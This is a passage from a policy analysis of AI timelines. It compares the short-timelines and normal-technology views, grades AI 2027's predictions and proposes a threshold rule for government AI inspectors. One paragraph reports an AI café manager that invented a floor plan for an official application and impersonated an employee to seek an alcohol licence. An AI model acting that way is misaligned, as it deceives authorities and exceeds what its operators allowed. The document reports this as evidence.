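Four kinds of evidence distinguish the two views better than benchmarks do. Neither side has published values for them, so the values in the middle columns are guesses based on each side's general position.

| Indicator at the end of 2028 | Short-timelines view | Normal-technology view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messy real-world work | AI finishes most month-long projects reliably | AI often fails without help | Few tests exist |
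| Research acceleration due to AI | More than twofold at several developers, and rising | Modest, or limited by outside bottlenecks | Developers control the evidence |
| Jobs handed over without human checking | Common inside AI companies | Rare, because people become supervisors | Few organisations publish figures |
| Adoption in high-stakes sectors | Could be fast or slow | Slow, with people reviewing decisions | Slow adoption is compatible with both views |

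Wiblin calls the gap between tidy and messy tasks one of the largest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. In one attempt to measure it, the company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The café's AI manager hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier. It also invented a floor plan for an official application, impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence, and bought 120 eggs although the café couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

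Wiblin says he would update a lot towards AGI if AI-run businesses competed successfully with human-run ones. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so a fair threshold would be based on comparing many AI-run businesses with similar ones run by people. A newer test, AA-Briefcase, gives models a month's work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files. When Wiblin recorded his review in July, the best model completed every part of a task only about 3% of the time.

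Both groups expected AI to remain unreliable for some years. The *AI 2027* team thought it would plausibly stop failing at simple errands within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take much longer.

The gap between AI performance on benchmarks and in real work is easier to track inside AI companies. Naam calculates that at 80% success, benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 times those OpenAI's agents manage in real research, and 41 times those Google's agents manage. METR's testers were new to each task, which may explain as much as a tenfold difference, but not the whole gap. Naam thinks the ratio is growing, but if it fell towards ten over the next two years, that would support the short-timelines view.

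Research acceleration is closest to the mechanism the two sides disagree about, but people measure it in several ways that are easy to confuse. Staff surveys measure personal productivity, METR's headline estimate includes the speedup in progress from all causes, and Lifland and colleagues count only the speedup due to AI. Lifland and colleagues point out that making progress 1.7 times as fast is much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

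METR's estimate is an imperfect signpost. Infobae reports that it could exaggerate the acceleration because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny, the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers' models. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Another year of data would help because an unusual starting point matters less as the series gets longer.

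Few organisations publish how many jobs they have handed to AI without human checking. The lack of checking matters because Narayanan and Kapoor already expect people to spend more of their time supervising machines, so a company could give AI 90% of its tasks and still fit their view if employees checked the results. Auditors could count the changes that agents make to important systems before anyone reviews them. They would also need to check that reviewers read the work, since an employee who approves 500 changes an hour isn't really reviewing them.

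In medicine, the decisions doctors hand over to AI matter more than the number of doctors who use it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing diagnosis to a chatbot. If, by 2029, half of hospitals let AI make diagnoses that no doctor reviewed, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. Slow adoption would be much weaker evidence for either view, since both allow for it.

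Early user counts can also mislead. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people cited as proof of unusually fast diffusion. A year later it apparently had only 200 million. People can try a new product out of curiosity within two months, but reorganising a workplace takes longer.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* can be tested more directly because it makes many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the earliest of these predictions with events and estimated that progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

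| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading American developer's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | Central path of the authors' original model | 1.04 times that pace |

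The time horizon result depends on which prediction it is compared with. Progress moved at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the authors' published graph, which contained an error. The speed-up of software research was also well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. They judged that most of their non-numerical predictions were on pace.

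The 65% figure depends on how the results are combined. It comes from averaging within categories first, so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 numerical predictions, don't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

The scenario's rapid acceleration begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), which puts the start of the acceleration at the end of 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence in mid-2029. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

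The evidence is mixed on whether AI is keeping pace with the scenario's numbers for the end of 2026. In the scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year, and its models have an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours. Anthropic passed that earnings figure by September, but Todd, cited by Naam, estimates that the best current models have a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours. Lifland and colleagues, however, think AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

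None of this yet settles the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor. A scenario can describe 2025 and 2026 well and still be wrong about 2027, when its fictional company automates AI research. Its authors warned that by the end of 2026 it would be hard to know whether AI research was about to accelerate.

### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor name two fairly clear developments that would count against their view of AI as a normal technology. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of the joint essay. If one of their claims is wrong, they expect the others probably are too, because all of them depend on the same account of how technology affects society.

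The second condition is hard to use as a trigger, since they doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even after building it. More practically, they want HAL, their project for testing AI agents, to give early warning when agents reach the ability needed to transform a particular field. Reaching such a threshold wouldn't refute their view, because they regard capability as necessary but not always sufficient. Their view would gain support if the field still changed slowly, and lose some if it changed within a year or two.

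The AI Futures Project tracks studies of how much AI speeds up research, company revenue and valuations, coding time horizons, and other benchmarks. When it moved its dates earlier in April 2026, its reasons included faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought AI would need to take over coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change may have been sensible, but a threshold would be useless to a government that moved it after seeing each new model.

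These measures mostly help the group estimate when AI will transform the world, and poor results would first lead it to push back its dates. It is less clear what would persuade the group that its account of the mechanism is wrong. If a developer automated nearly all of its research and progress was no faster a year later, that would be good evidence against the account.

The sides also differ over which evidence to trust. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Hanania says people like him who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while the other side listens to people in the industry. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because investors can be unaware of what a company keeps secret and insiders can believe their own publicity.

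In their joint essay, the two groups said they were working together on metrics to show which future was approaching. As of late November 2026, they don't appear to have published any, so governments will have to choose their own until they do.

### A complete rule

The following rule is for a government that already has a small inspection team with the power to grow. The numbers are illustrative.

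| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How much AI has sped up a developer's progress since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, as estimated by independent evaluators who can see unreleased models |
| First threshold | 1.5 times at one developer |
| First action | Within 30 days, start recruiting and vetting enough inspectors to double the team |
| Second threshold | 1.5 times at two developers, or at one developer in two half-yearly assessments running |
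| Second action | Within 30 days, appoint the new inspectors and begin examining models that developers use only internally |
| Person responsible | The head of the inspection body, who must act or publish reasons for not acting within 14 days |
| Missing evidence | If a developer withholds evidence the evaluators consider essential, the head treats the threshold as reached |
| Ending | If two assessments running fall below 1.2, the extra inspectors move to other work |
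| Review date | 1 June 2027, then every six months |

METR's November report would already have triggered the first action. Benchmark scores at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. AI's contribution was therefore a speedup of about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times, above the threshold of 1.5. The second action would still require another assessment or a comparable result at a second company.

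The rule also has to work if the acceleration stops. Mowshowitz warns against plans that assume more time than a 2027 timeline allows, and equally against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. The first action therefore requires few resources, and the rule includes a condition for stopping.

### How signposts go wrong

Claude Mythos Preview seemed to give Anthropic six months of progress in three. In July, Wiblin thought this was probably a one-off jump from training a much larger model, because progress had returned to its old rate over the next two months. A minister who had raised the alarm in the spring would have looked mistaken then, but by November METR's data showed sustained acceleration, which supported the warning.

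Some false alarms are unavoidable. For example, if sustained acceleration is happening in 20 of 100 cases, and an assessment detects it 80% of the time but also reports it in 10% of the other cases, the assessment raises 24 alarms, of which 8 are false. Requiring two positive assessments in a row cuts the false share from a third to about 6%, if their errors are independent. But it also misses 36% of the real cases and takes another six months, during which capability that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold. One way to handle both problems is to take a modest action after the first positive assessment and a stricter one after the second.

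Alarms can also come too late because the best models are not public. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that without these models, an outsider could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Evaluators therefore need to see internal models, and planners need to set thresholds low enough to leave time to respond.

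Other indicators stop working because AI reaches the top of the scale. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By the following July, AI graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, so the test can record little further progress. METR's longest tasks have a similar problem. The profit of an AI-run business has no such upper limit, though it is a noisier measure. Whoever is responsible for an indicator should choose its replacement while the old one still works, so that planners can compare the two over a few months.

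Developers supply most of the figures, and a rule like this one would give them a reason to keep those figures below the threshold. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company's redactions limit what outsiders can learn from METR's report. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and wants companies to compete to publish more, as OpenAI and Google have begun to do. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its safety policy. That will be useful, but Anthropic will still choose what to show. A government can require access for its own evaluators and compare their results with evidence that is harder to adjust, such as audited revenue and electricity use.
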